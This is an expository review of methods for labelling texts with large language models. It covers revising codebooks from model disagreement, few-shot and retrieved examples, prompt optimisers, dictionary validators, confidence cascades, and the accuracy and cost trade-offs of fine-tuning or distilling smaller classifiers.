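Experts can take months to write a good codebook. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, looked for a quicker way to improve one. They used transcripts of online mathematics tutoring, and the task was to label what the tutor was doing in each remark, such as giving a hint or praising the student's effort. There were 30 labels, including "none". Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates had spent six months labelling remarks, settling their disagreements each week and revising the codebook.

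The researchers went back to the codebook as it stood at the start. They had six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply it to 6,595 new remarks, and measured how far the models disagreed on each one:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

Here *p* is the share of the models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree, 1 if each gives a different label, and about 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels. A high value suggests that the codebook has a gap or an unclear boundary.

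They then tried three ways of using the two experts' help with the disputed remarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions each time. In one, the experts edited changes that the model had drafted. In another, each expert answered 36 questions about the boundaries between labels. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and gave a reason for every label. Finally, the six original models used each codebook to label 4,032 other remarks.

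| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, edited by the experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised from the experts' answers to questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

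The model's own drafts did not improve the results, probably because the disputed remarks show where a boundary is unclear but not which side the experts would choose. Editing the drafts hardly helped either. Labels with reasons did show which side to choose, and most of the improvement came on the ten labels the models had disagreed about most, where weighted F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

The 2.8 hours understate the expert time involved. The experts had finished the six-month project before they labelled the 60 remarks, so the reasons they gave drew on what they had learned from it. Experts new to the data might give much less useful reasons. The result suggests that the experts' codebook left out a lot of what they knew. It is weaker evidence that a few hours can replace months of work.

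Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the remarks got the wrong label, which is too many for most uses without further checking. The task is hard for people too. The two experts initially disagreed about 336 of 825 early remarks, so on average each expert's own labels could have matched the final consensus on at most about 80% of them. Some of the errors may be in the gold labels, because the experts didn't revisit settled labels when they later changed the codebook.

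### Worked examples in the prompt

*Few-shot* prompting puts some labelled texts in the prompt, usually the same ones every time. Four studies compared scores with and without these examples. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) covers why Turkish papers cite other work, and *LAMUS* (2026) covers the role of each sentence in American court decisions. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) uses legal clauses with 100 possible labels, and *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses toxic comments from five datasets.

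| Task | Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish citations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 89.1% with one, 87.9% with five |
| Turkish citations | GPT-4o | 88.4% | 81.4% with one, 78.8% with five |
| Court decisions | Llama-3-8B | 67.2% | 53.9% with 100 |
| Legal clauses | Qwen3-32B | 57.1 (macro-F1) | 57.8 (macro-F1) |
| Toxic comments | Average of nine models | 80.3% | 81.5% with four |

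Performance on court decisions probably fell because the examples were generic legal scenarios, while the test sentences came from criminal courts in Texas, with their own terms and ways of arguing. Llama did worse as it received more of these examples. Examples from the wrong collection can evidently give worse results than letting the model rely on its general knowledge.

Casanova and colleagues tested how many errors a better prompt can correct by giving models each dataset's definition of toxicity, four examples, or both. They also tried automatically chosen examples. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. That would have raised accuracy by about seven points if the longer prompts had introduced no new errors. The best average gain, from the definition alone, was 1.7 points, so the prompts must also have turned many correct labels into wrong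 ones. When a model had been more than 90% confident in a wrong label, the additions corrected it only 21% of the time. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow definitions better.

Examples can work well when they come from the task itself. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on finding and labelling named entities in texts about artificial intelligence and literature. Researchers put 0 to 300 expert-labelled examples in a model's prompt, had it label 2,000 texts, and trained a small model on the labelled texts. The small model improved greatly as the number of examples rose to about 75–100, and hardly at all after that.

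Tichý and colleagues compared two prompts for tagging parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters, one containing the complete tagging guide and the other containing the whole labelled training set. Accuracy was about the same, but macro-F1 was about 10% higher with the training set, so the gain was probably on the rare tags.

Examples may not be enough for a harder annotation scheme. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) sorts changes in policy into five categories. Examples improved GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only modestly, while fine-tuning an open-weight model on expert labels produced a large gain.

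### Retrieving similar cases

Software can choose different examples for each text instead of using the same ones every time. It converts every labelled text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new text arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the labelled texts with the most similar lists, and puts them in the prompt with their labels.

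Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* on the three political datasets that Halterman and Keith used, with results scored by weighted F1.

| Dataset | Retrieved examples | Mistral-7B, codebook only | Mistral-7B, with examples | Llama-3.3-70B, codebook only | Llama-3.3-70B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 8 | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.570 |
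| Political violence in Pakistan | 20 | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.806 |
| American protests | 10 | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.652 | 0.639 |

The gains on the first two datasets were much larger than those from fixed examples. Using similar examples was essential, since random ones lowered the score in every comparison.

However, most of the gain came from having a large collection of labelled texts (about 5,700 manifesto sentences and 21,000 reports from Pakistan), not from the language model. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which gives each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours without using a language model. This achieved about three-quarters of Mistral-7B's gain on the manifestos and about 90% on the Pakistani data. A project with 200 labelled texts is unlikely to get the same result, because the nearest neighbour will often not be very similar to the text being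 labelled.

Retrieved examples also tie the model to past labelling decisions. Mishra and colleagues moved every codebook definition to a different label but left the old labels on the retrieved examples. Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new definitions. When they relabelled the examples to match, its score rose to between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. A project that changes its codebook therefore has to relabel its examples too, or the model will probably keep applying the old rules. Fine-tuning has the same weakness. It increased two small models' agreement with the original labels on all three datasets but rarely improved how well they followed the altered definitions.

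The evidence for retrieval comes mainly from open-weight models, and stronger models may gain less from it. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper on defamatory speech under German criminal law, cites an experiment with clinical notes in which retrieval did best across seven open-weight models and the smaller models gained most.

### Letting software write the prompt

*Prompt optimisers* try many prompts on labelled texts and keep the one that scores best. The annotation system *CALICO* (2026) includes several. MIPROv2 searches combinations of instructions and examples, GEPA has a model comment on earlier failures and rewrite the prompt, and OPRO asks a model for new prompts based on how previous ones scored.

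They have a poor record on specialist classification:

- On the legal clauses, Gupta and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 47.2 from MIPROv2 and 52.4 from GEPA, compared with 57.1 from a plain prompt.
- On toxic comments, automatically chosen examples left the nine models' average unchanged and lowered two Llama models by three to four points.
- On Turkish citations, the optimised prompt reached 86.5%, about two points below the best plain prompt.
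- On the tutoring transcripts, He, Zhou and colleagues ran two optimisers in a pilot, with labels on which the models agreed standing in for expert ones. The resulting codebooks scored 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 55.0% for the codebook they started from.

An optimiser can also find a prompt that scores well for the wrong reason. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried more than fifty times to improve a prompt, guided by expert labels. One early prompt scored 0.81 on the project's combined measure, although it placed 99% of the records at the midpoint of a scoring band. The researchers used diagnostic checks as well as the score to decide which prompts to accept. They also rejected a version with worked examples.

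Gupta and colleagues had more success with a narrower method, which uses the model's mistakes to write rules for particular pairs of labels. For example, a shop's catalogue may separate "Women's Western Wear" from "Women's Ethnic Wear" in a way that no outsider could guess. The method has four steps:

1. The model labels the training texts, and software counts which pairs of labels it confuses most.
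2. For each mistake on those pairs, a language model writes down what in the text points to the correct label.
3. It condenses these notes into one rule for each pair.
4. For each new text, software draws up a shortlist of likely labels, adds the labels that the model tends to confuse with them, and puts the relevant rules in the prompt.

This raised Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 on a product catalogue with 351 labels from 65.5 to 76.7, though shortlisting alone had raised it to 72.3. On the legal clauses, the score rose only from 57.1 to 58.9, even with 60,000 labelled clauses to learn from. The researchers reviewed 50 of the catalogue rules themselves and accepted 87% on average, so an expert should read such rules before anyone relies on them.

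On the catalogue, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 81.7 and the rules scored 76.7 when both had all 12,300 labelled products. With a tenth of the products, about three per label, RoBERTa fell to 31.8 and the rules to 70.2. A language model starts with a reasonable idea of what most labels mean and only needs correcting, whereas RoBERTa has to learn each label from the examples.

### Checking answers against a dictionary

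Software can also check a model's answers. In Tichý and colleagues' Old English task, each answer was a dictionary headword. A *validator*, an ordinary program with no language model in it, looked for the answer among the headwords in an Old English dictionary that fit the word's part of speech. It accepted the answer if it found a match, allowing for known spelling variants. Otherwise, it had the model choose again from up to 30 headwords with similar spellings.

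The validator improved all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 points in accuracy and 20.5 in macro-F1. Macro-F1 rose more because every headword a model invents counts as an extra label with an F1 of zero, and the validator removed most of those. The weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, gained the most accuracy (12.7 points) but still finished last.

The validator intervened in 3,418 of 36,998 answers, correcting 2,715 wrong answers and making 220 right ones wrong. Changing an answer to the dictionary's spelling was much safer than having the model try again. The 563 spelling changes corrected 560 answers and made one wrong, while the 2,855 second attempts corrected 2,155 and made 219 wrong.

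Some of the remaining problems come from gaps in the validator's word list. It lacked some headwords that the gold labels used, including *mann*, so the validator would reject those correct answers. It also accepted any headword that existed, even if it was wrong for the sentence.

The second limitation matters most for other tasks. A dictionary check works when there are thousands of possible answers and many of the model's mistakes are not valid answers. For example, it could reject a diagnosis code that doesn't exist. But it can't catch a hawkish sentence labelled "dovish", because "dovish" is a valid label.

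### Sending only the doubtful texts to a stronger model

In a *cascade*, a cheap model outputs a label and a confidence level for each text. The user keeps the labels whose confidence is above a chosen threshold and sends the other texts to a stronger, more expensive model or to a person.

Decision models suit the first stage. They are cheap to run because they assess all the permitted labels in one pass instead of generating an answer token by token. They can also return only permitted labels, and in Ibrahim and Zaki's main evaluation, 23,703 calls to such models produced no invalid answers.

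*Expected calibration error* is the usual measure of whether a model's confidence can be trusted. To calculate it, researchers sort the labels into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more labels. Suppose a model labels 100 texts with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, and labels another 100 with 65% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 7.5 points, or 0.075.

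A cascade needs confidence that is higher for right labels than for wrong ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right on 70% of texts and reports 70% confidence for every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which texts to send on. In Ibrahim and Zaki's results, one very small decision model had a lower median calibration error than Jev (0.128 compared with 0.157), yet its confidence was almost useless for separating right labels from wrong ones.

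Their main cascade paired Jev with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a threshold of 0.8, it reached a median accuracy of 67.4% over 15 tasks at 56% of the cost of Gemini alone, which reached 67.8%. Jev costs about 3% as much as Gemini per text, so roughly half of the texts must have gone to Gemini.

With weaker partners, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the partner alone. Jev with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 63.9% at 27% of the cost of Haiku alone, which reached 62.2%. This is possible because the two models make different mistakes, and the cascade uses Jev's labels only for the texts on which Jev is most likely to be right.

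The cascade saves little money unless the collection is very large. At the study's average prices, labelling 100,000 texts costs about $86 with Gemini alone and $48 with the cascade. An expert's time to check the threshold would probably cost more than the $38 saved. For ten million texts, the cascade saves nearly $3,800, so the check is clearly worth paying for.

The check is necessary because the same confidence threshold gives different accuracy on different tasks. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 97.5% of the time on figurative language and 61.1% of the time on predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. On the empathy task, its confident labels were hardly more accurate than its labels overall, so a cascade would have saved money but kept mostly wrong labels.

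A model's confidence also doesn't show whether its instructions are faulty. Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions of toxicity from other datasets. With the worst of these definitions, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.4%, but average confidence stayed at about 88%.

Some of these problems are easy to correct. Ibrahim and Zaki adjusted each model's confidence by a single factor, fitted on three pilot tasks, and several cheap language models became better calibrated than Jev. The adjustment corrects general overconfidence but doesn't change the order of the texts, so it couldn't fix the problems with the empathy task.

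Disagreement between models is another possible signal of errors, and is useful when a proprietary model's probabilities aren't available. In the tutoring study, accuracy on the 825 early remarks fell as disagreement among three models rose. This signal can miss errors that the models share, as on the court decisions, where they agreed almost perfectly after discussion.

### How many expert labels each method needs

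All of these methods depend on experts' decisions about the task, but they need very different amounts of them.

| Method | What the experiments used |
|---|---|
| Revising a codebook from disputed cases | 120 labels with reasons, from experts who already knew the task |
| Fixed examples in the prompt | Most of the gain by 75–100 labels, in one study |
| Retrieving similar cases | About 4,700 to 21,000 labels |
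| Rules for confusable labels | 12,300 labels, or about 1,200 with a loss of 6.5 points |
| Checking against a dictionary | A dictionary, and no labels to run the check |
| Cascade | Labels to check the confidence on each task |

The dictionary check also has to be tested against gold labels, because without them nobody could have known that it corrected 2,715 answers and spoiled only 220. A gap in the dictionary could have made the check harmful without making its output look any less orderly.

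Casanova and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels. The user asks each model to explain a concept such as toxicity in its own words, and software measures how similar the explanation is to the codebook's definition. Within a task, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (r = 0.41). This explains only about 17% of the variation in accuracy, so the check can help users choose which models to test but can't replace testing them.

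Each project also needs to keep some labels for the final test. Suppose a project has 500 labelled texts and uses 120 of them to revise its codebook. If the model is 65% accurate, the project could use the other 380 to estimate that accuracy to within about 4.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gain as large as the 11.5 points in the tutoring study, but not a gain of two or three points.

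The revised codebook, labelled examples and dictionary last longer than a tuned model because they still work when a provider replaces the model. A team can also use the labels held back for testing to check whether the replacement is any better.

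## When is it better to train a smaller model?

People who can't fine-tune a leading proprietary model can still train a smaller model and run it themselves. This is usually worth doing if the codebook is stable, experts have labelled at least several hundred texts, and the collection either contains millions of texts or can't be shared outside the organisation. In most other cases a prompted model is cheaper and may be just as accurate. Even so, RoBERTa models fine-tuned in 2023 still beat the best language models of 2026 on 9 of 17 social-science tasks.

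### Three ways to build one

RoBERTa is an *encoder*, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning but doesn't write text. To make it a classifier, the user adds a final layer with one output per label and trains the whole model on texts that experts have labelled. Encoders have at most a few hundred million weights, so training and running them takes little compute. Training takes even less compute if the user leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the final layer.

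Another way is to fine-tune an open-weight language model, usually with LoRA. The model may be a hundred times the size of an encoder and needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU). But the user can put the codebook in its prompt, so the expert labels only need to cover what the codebook leaves out.

The third way is *distillation*. A large model labels thousands of texts, and the user trains a small model on those labels. Experts only need to label enough texts to test the result.

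### What 500 expert labels can do

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested several of these options on the same labels. They took 24 published papers, most of which had trained a model for a particular task, and replaced each paper's method with the decision model Jev. With only a prompt, Jev matched the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all eight test sets where the paper's method had not learned from the task's own labels, but on only four of the 38 where the method had.

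They then chose 13 cases in which prompted Jev had done worse than the paper's method, and gave each approach 500 training labels. The table shows how much of the gap each approach closed.

| Approach | Median share of gap closed | Cases matching the paper's method | Median cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Rewriting Jev's questions and combining its answers | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
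| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

The LoRA result is impressive because the papers' own models had usually been trained on far more labels. An hour of GPU time is also cheap. But all the approaches except the simple adjustment used another 376 to 1,000 labels to choose between versions, so they needed about 900 to 1,500 in total.

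Jev is also much less accurate than the best language models on most tasks, so training would probably gain less over a prompted frontier model. Eight of the 13 cases were chosen because their labels depended heavily on conventions, which favours training, but the results on the other five were nearly the same.

Encoders can also fail to learn. On a task about the relation between events in the news, the fine-tuned encoder scored 30.8, and Jev scored 54.4 with a plain prompt. A user who trains an encoder on a few hundred labels should train it several times and check that the scores are similar.

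### Where trained models win

In finance, Liu and colleagues compared zero-shot decision models with three versions of FinBERT, an encoder trained on financial text, each fine-tuned for one task. FinBERT was more accurate on all three:

| Task | Fine-tuned FinBERT | Better decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | 93% | 81% |
| Forward-looking statements in company filings | 92% | 80% |
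| Environmental, social and governance topics | 99% | 94% |

Much of the gap on company filings came from one label, for non-specific statements about the future. FinBERT found 91% of them, Jev 65% and GPT-6 Luna 53%. The boundary between specific and non-specific statements is a convention, which FinBERT had learned from examples.

Large label sets also favour training. One of Šuppa and Kopčan's tasks is to assign codes from a list of 1,154 to reports of medical device problems. The trained model had a macro-F1 of 54.0, compared with 43.0 for the best prompted language model in the original paper and 32.9 for Jev. But on a biomedical task with only six labels, classifying sentences in research abstracts, Jev matched the paper's method with an F1 of 90.8.

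Some of the benefit of training is that the model learns to keep to the labelling scheme. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) sorts documents into 51 subcategories. Fine-tuning raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 8.7 points on the broad categories and by 29.2 points on keeping to the permitted subcategories. The tuned model beat prompted frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark and by 7.4 points on separate real data. It therefore makes sense to try restricting a prompted model to the permitted labels before deciding that it needs training.

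Hospital data give a more extreme result. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the notes of a New York hospital system and fine-tuned it on five tasks. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged 85.2%, compared with 80.5% for a fine-tuned model 70 times its size and 72.5% for the prompted DeepSeek R1. This result is less relevant to annotation because four of the five tasks were to predict events such as readmission or death, which an annotator may not be able to tell from a note.

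### Where the prompted model wins

For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), law students labelled passages from 42 American tax opinions as rule, analysis, conclusion, background facts or procedural history, and a law professor settled the final version. GPT-5.4 was given the label definitions and the whole opinion but no labelled examples, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.79. The best trained classifier, built on the legal encoder Legal-BERT, scored 0.71. The difference was largest on conclusions, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 and Legal-BERT 0.45.

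About half of GPT-5.4's lead over the classifiers came from context. It scored 0.75 when it was given only the passage, as the classifiers were. The classifiers also had just 718 labelled training passages, and only their final layer was trained, so full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. The labels probably helped GPT-5.4 too, because lawyers commonly distinguish rules from conclusions and its training data contains thousands of examples.

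*LAMUS*, which uses similar labels for court decisions, reports that fine-tuning clearly beat prompting. But its prompted models included some as small as Llama-3-8B, so the two studies are compatible. A small open model needs training on this task, but a strong proprietary one may not.

Results can also differ between tasks in the same language. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most did worse on genre and topic. People have roughly the same idea of what a negative remark is, but genre categories depend on who defines them.

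### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how a model's score changes with the number of labelled examples. Schlee and colleagues published one for the FOMC sentences. They trained RoBERTa on 13,017 sentences that Gemma 4 31B had labelled, then fine-tuned it on different numbers of expert labels. They also tested a system that combined RoBERTa with Gemma's answer and market data such as interest rates. The scores are weighted F1 on 418 sentences from 2015 to 2022, all later than the training sentences.

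| Expert labels | RoBERTa | Combined system | Gemma 4 31B, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| 119 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| 236 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| 471 | 65.4 | 68.1 | 64.1 |
| 710 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| 945 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 64.1 |
| 1,181 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 64.1 |

RoBERTa overtook Gemma at about 240 labels and then barely improved, even with five times as many. Its final lead of two points is within the margin of error of about 4.5 points for 418 sentences. Gemma also used the short 2023 prompt, which left out the codebook's rules on eight topics, so a fuller prompt might have achieved the same gain with less work than labelling.

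Other learning curves suggest that the number of labels needed depends mostly on how subtle the categories are. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained very simple classifiers, based on short strings of characters, for several African languages. They needed 400 to 800 labels per language to reach 90–95% of their best possible score on news topics. For sentiment in social media posts, they needed thousands and still performed poorly.

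A handful of examples is rarely enough to train a smaller model that outperforms a general-purpose one. Liu and colleagues compared Jev and GPT-6 Luna with classifiers trained on top of a frozen encoder with eight examples per label. One of the two models, given no examples, beat the classifiers on 12 of 13 tasks.

### Training on a large model's labels

A small model trained on a large model's labels is harmed less by random mistakes than by consistent ones. Suppose the large model labels 100 similar sentences about falling unemployment and gets 15 wrong at random. The small model mostly learns the correct pattern from the other 85 and may end up more accurate than the large model. But if the large model labels every sentence about a shrinking trade deficit "neutral" when the codebook says "dovish", the small model learns that error as a rule, and more labels from the large model reinforce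 it.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this as a formula:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. P is the true probability of each label for a text, P_S is the probability that the large model assigns it, and P̂ is the small model's estimate. More training texts bring the small model closer to the large one, which shrinks the term on the right, but they don't change the distance between the large model and the true probabilities.

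In one study, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 93.8% accuracy when trained on human labels and 93.0% when trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On political manifestos, switching from human labels to Qwen's lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 71.5% and macro-F1 from 79.4 to 60.6, mainly because both models did badly on rare labels. Training also became less stable. Across five runs on the same manifesto labels, RoBERTa gave the same answer every time for 82% of texts when trained on human labels, but for only 30% when trained on Qwen's. The labelling models were small and date from 2024, so a current frontier model would pass on fewer errors.

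A larger experiment had much more favourable results. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowd workers, GPT-5.2 or the open-weight Qwen3.5. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over four encoders, all tested on comments that several people had labelled.

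| Training labels | Crowd workers | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| 3,800 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| About 24,800 | – | 75.0 | 73.5 |

The 3,800 crowd labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for $28. One of the four encoders still did better when trained on the human labels. Just one crowd worker labelled each training comment, and the workers agreed only moderately (alpha of 0.43), so expert labels would have been a harder test.

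The errors followed the pattern that Lu and Smith describe. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and every other version of the large models did so far more often than people too. Small encoders trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for encoders trained on human labels. A cascade that sends a person only the texts the encoder is unsure about would therefore miss more of the errors.

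Expert labels can offset some of this damage, so it often makes sense to combine them with model labels. In *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a hate-speech classifier trained on 200 human labels had an average AUC of 0.765. Adding a large Llama model's confident labels raised it to 0.865. Lu and Smith had their large model label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answer changed. This raised accuracy on the manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% from human labels alone. Repeated labelling can't reveal a systematic error, though, because the large model gives the same wrong label every time.

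In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), the large model lists several plausible labels for each text instead of choosing one, and the small model then learns which of them fits. This helps when the correct label is the large model's second choice.

### Whether the provider allows it

The big providers' terms generally restrict using a model's output to build competing models. Terms differ in how broadly they define competition, and providers can change them, so they may cover even a classifier that sorts one firm's contracts and hardly competes with ChatGPT or Claude. Anyone planning to train on a proprietary model's labels should read the current terms for their own account, and may need written permission to sell the classifier or publish its weights.

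Using an open-weight model as the teacher can avoid the problem. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and doesn't restrict how people use the output. Some other open-weight models have licences with conditions.

### One million texts

The cost of prompting grows with the number of texts, whereas most of the cost of training comes at the start. At the prices that Ibrahim and Zaki measured in September 2026, labelling one million similar texts would cost about $7,900 with Claude Fable 5.1, $860 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $55 with Gemma 4 31B.

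Suppose a project uses 2,000 expert labels to train and test a 27-billion-parameter model with LoRA. An expert who earns $60 an hour and labels one text a minute costs $1 per label, or $2,000 for the full set. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $3.90 an hour for a suitable GPU, so a training run of about an hour costs about $4. Running the tuned model on a million texts should cost about $55, the same as Gemma, which is of similar size. The total is roughly $2,060.

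Training becomes cheaper than prompting when the number of texts exceeds

initial cost / (price per text of the prompted model − price per text of the tuned model)

| Prompted model | Cost for a million texts | Training is cheaper above, at $1 per label | Training is cheaper above, at $5 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7,900 | 256,000 texts | 1.3 million texts |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $860 | 2.5 million texts | 12.5 million texts |
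| Gemma 4 31B | $55 | Never | Never |

At a million texts and $1 per label, training a smaller model is much cheaper than using Fable but more than twice as expensive as using Gemini. A price of $5 per label is more realistic for a lawyer or doctor who has to read a long passage, and at that price training costs more than using any of the three models. An encoder is cheaper to run than a 27-billion-parameter model, but even if running it cost nothing, it would take 36 million texts for training one to become cheaper than using Gemma.

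Several things move these thresholds:

- A prompted model needs expert labels for testing too. If 500 of the 2,000 labels are for testing, only 1,500 count as a cost of training, and the thresholds fall by about a quarter.
- Every $1,000 of staff time spent on training raises the threshold by about 130,000 texts against Fable and 1.25 million against Gemini.
- *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) blames the waste on sending texts one at a time. An 80% saving would cut Fable's bill to about $1,600, less than the cost of training, but the user would have to check that grouping the texts didn't change the labels.

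Distillation affects this choice more than any of these factors. Fable could label 25,000 texts for about $200, and an encoder trained on those labels could label the rest for very little. The project would pay for expert labels only for testing, which it needs to do anyway. If the provider's terms allow it and the encoder passes the test, this is the cheapest way to get labels close to an expensive model's on millions of texts.

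Accuracy can easily matter more than these prices. In the example, the tuned model costs $1,200 more than Gemini for a million texts. If it were five points more accurate, it would get 50,000 more labels right, at 2.4 cents each. That is a good price for a firm that will act on individual labels. A researcher who only wants a total could gain more from a few hundred expert labels and a statistical correction.

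### Reasons not to train

The strongest reason not to train a smaller model is that codebooks change. With a prompted model, the user edits a paragraph of the prompt and runs the texts again, but a trained model needs relabelled examples. Software can relabel them when two labels are merged, but when a label is split, experts have to reread every text that had it. If the label covers a quarter of 2,000 examples, they have to reread 500 texts, and then the model has to be trained and tested again.

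Training is also a poor fit for many small tasks. If a company has 20 questions to ask of 10,000 contract clauses, Gemini would answer all 200,000 for about $170, while 2,000 expert labels for each question would cost $40,000. One trained model can sometimes handle several tasks. Jiang and colleagues' model lost only 0.4 points on average when they trained it on all five tasks together, but they had hundreds of thousands of labelled notes for a single task.

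Somebody also has to maintain the model. A GPU rented all month at $3.90 an hour costs about $2,800, more than the expert labels in the example, so a small team should rent one only when it has texts to label. A classifier trained on last year's contracts may also miss a clause that lawyers now word differently, and only new expert labels will reveal this. One advantage is that no provider can withdraw a model that runs on its owner's computers.

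Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough, and they suggest trying one first because it costs little. If the prompt fails, the expert labels used to test it can become the first training examples, but the project then needs new labels for the final test.
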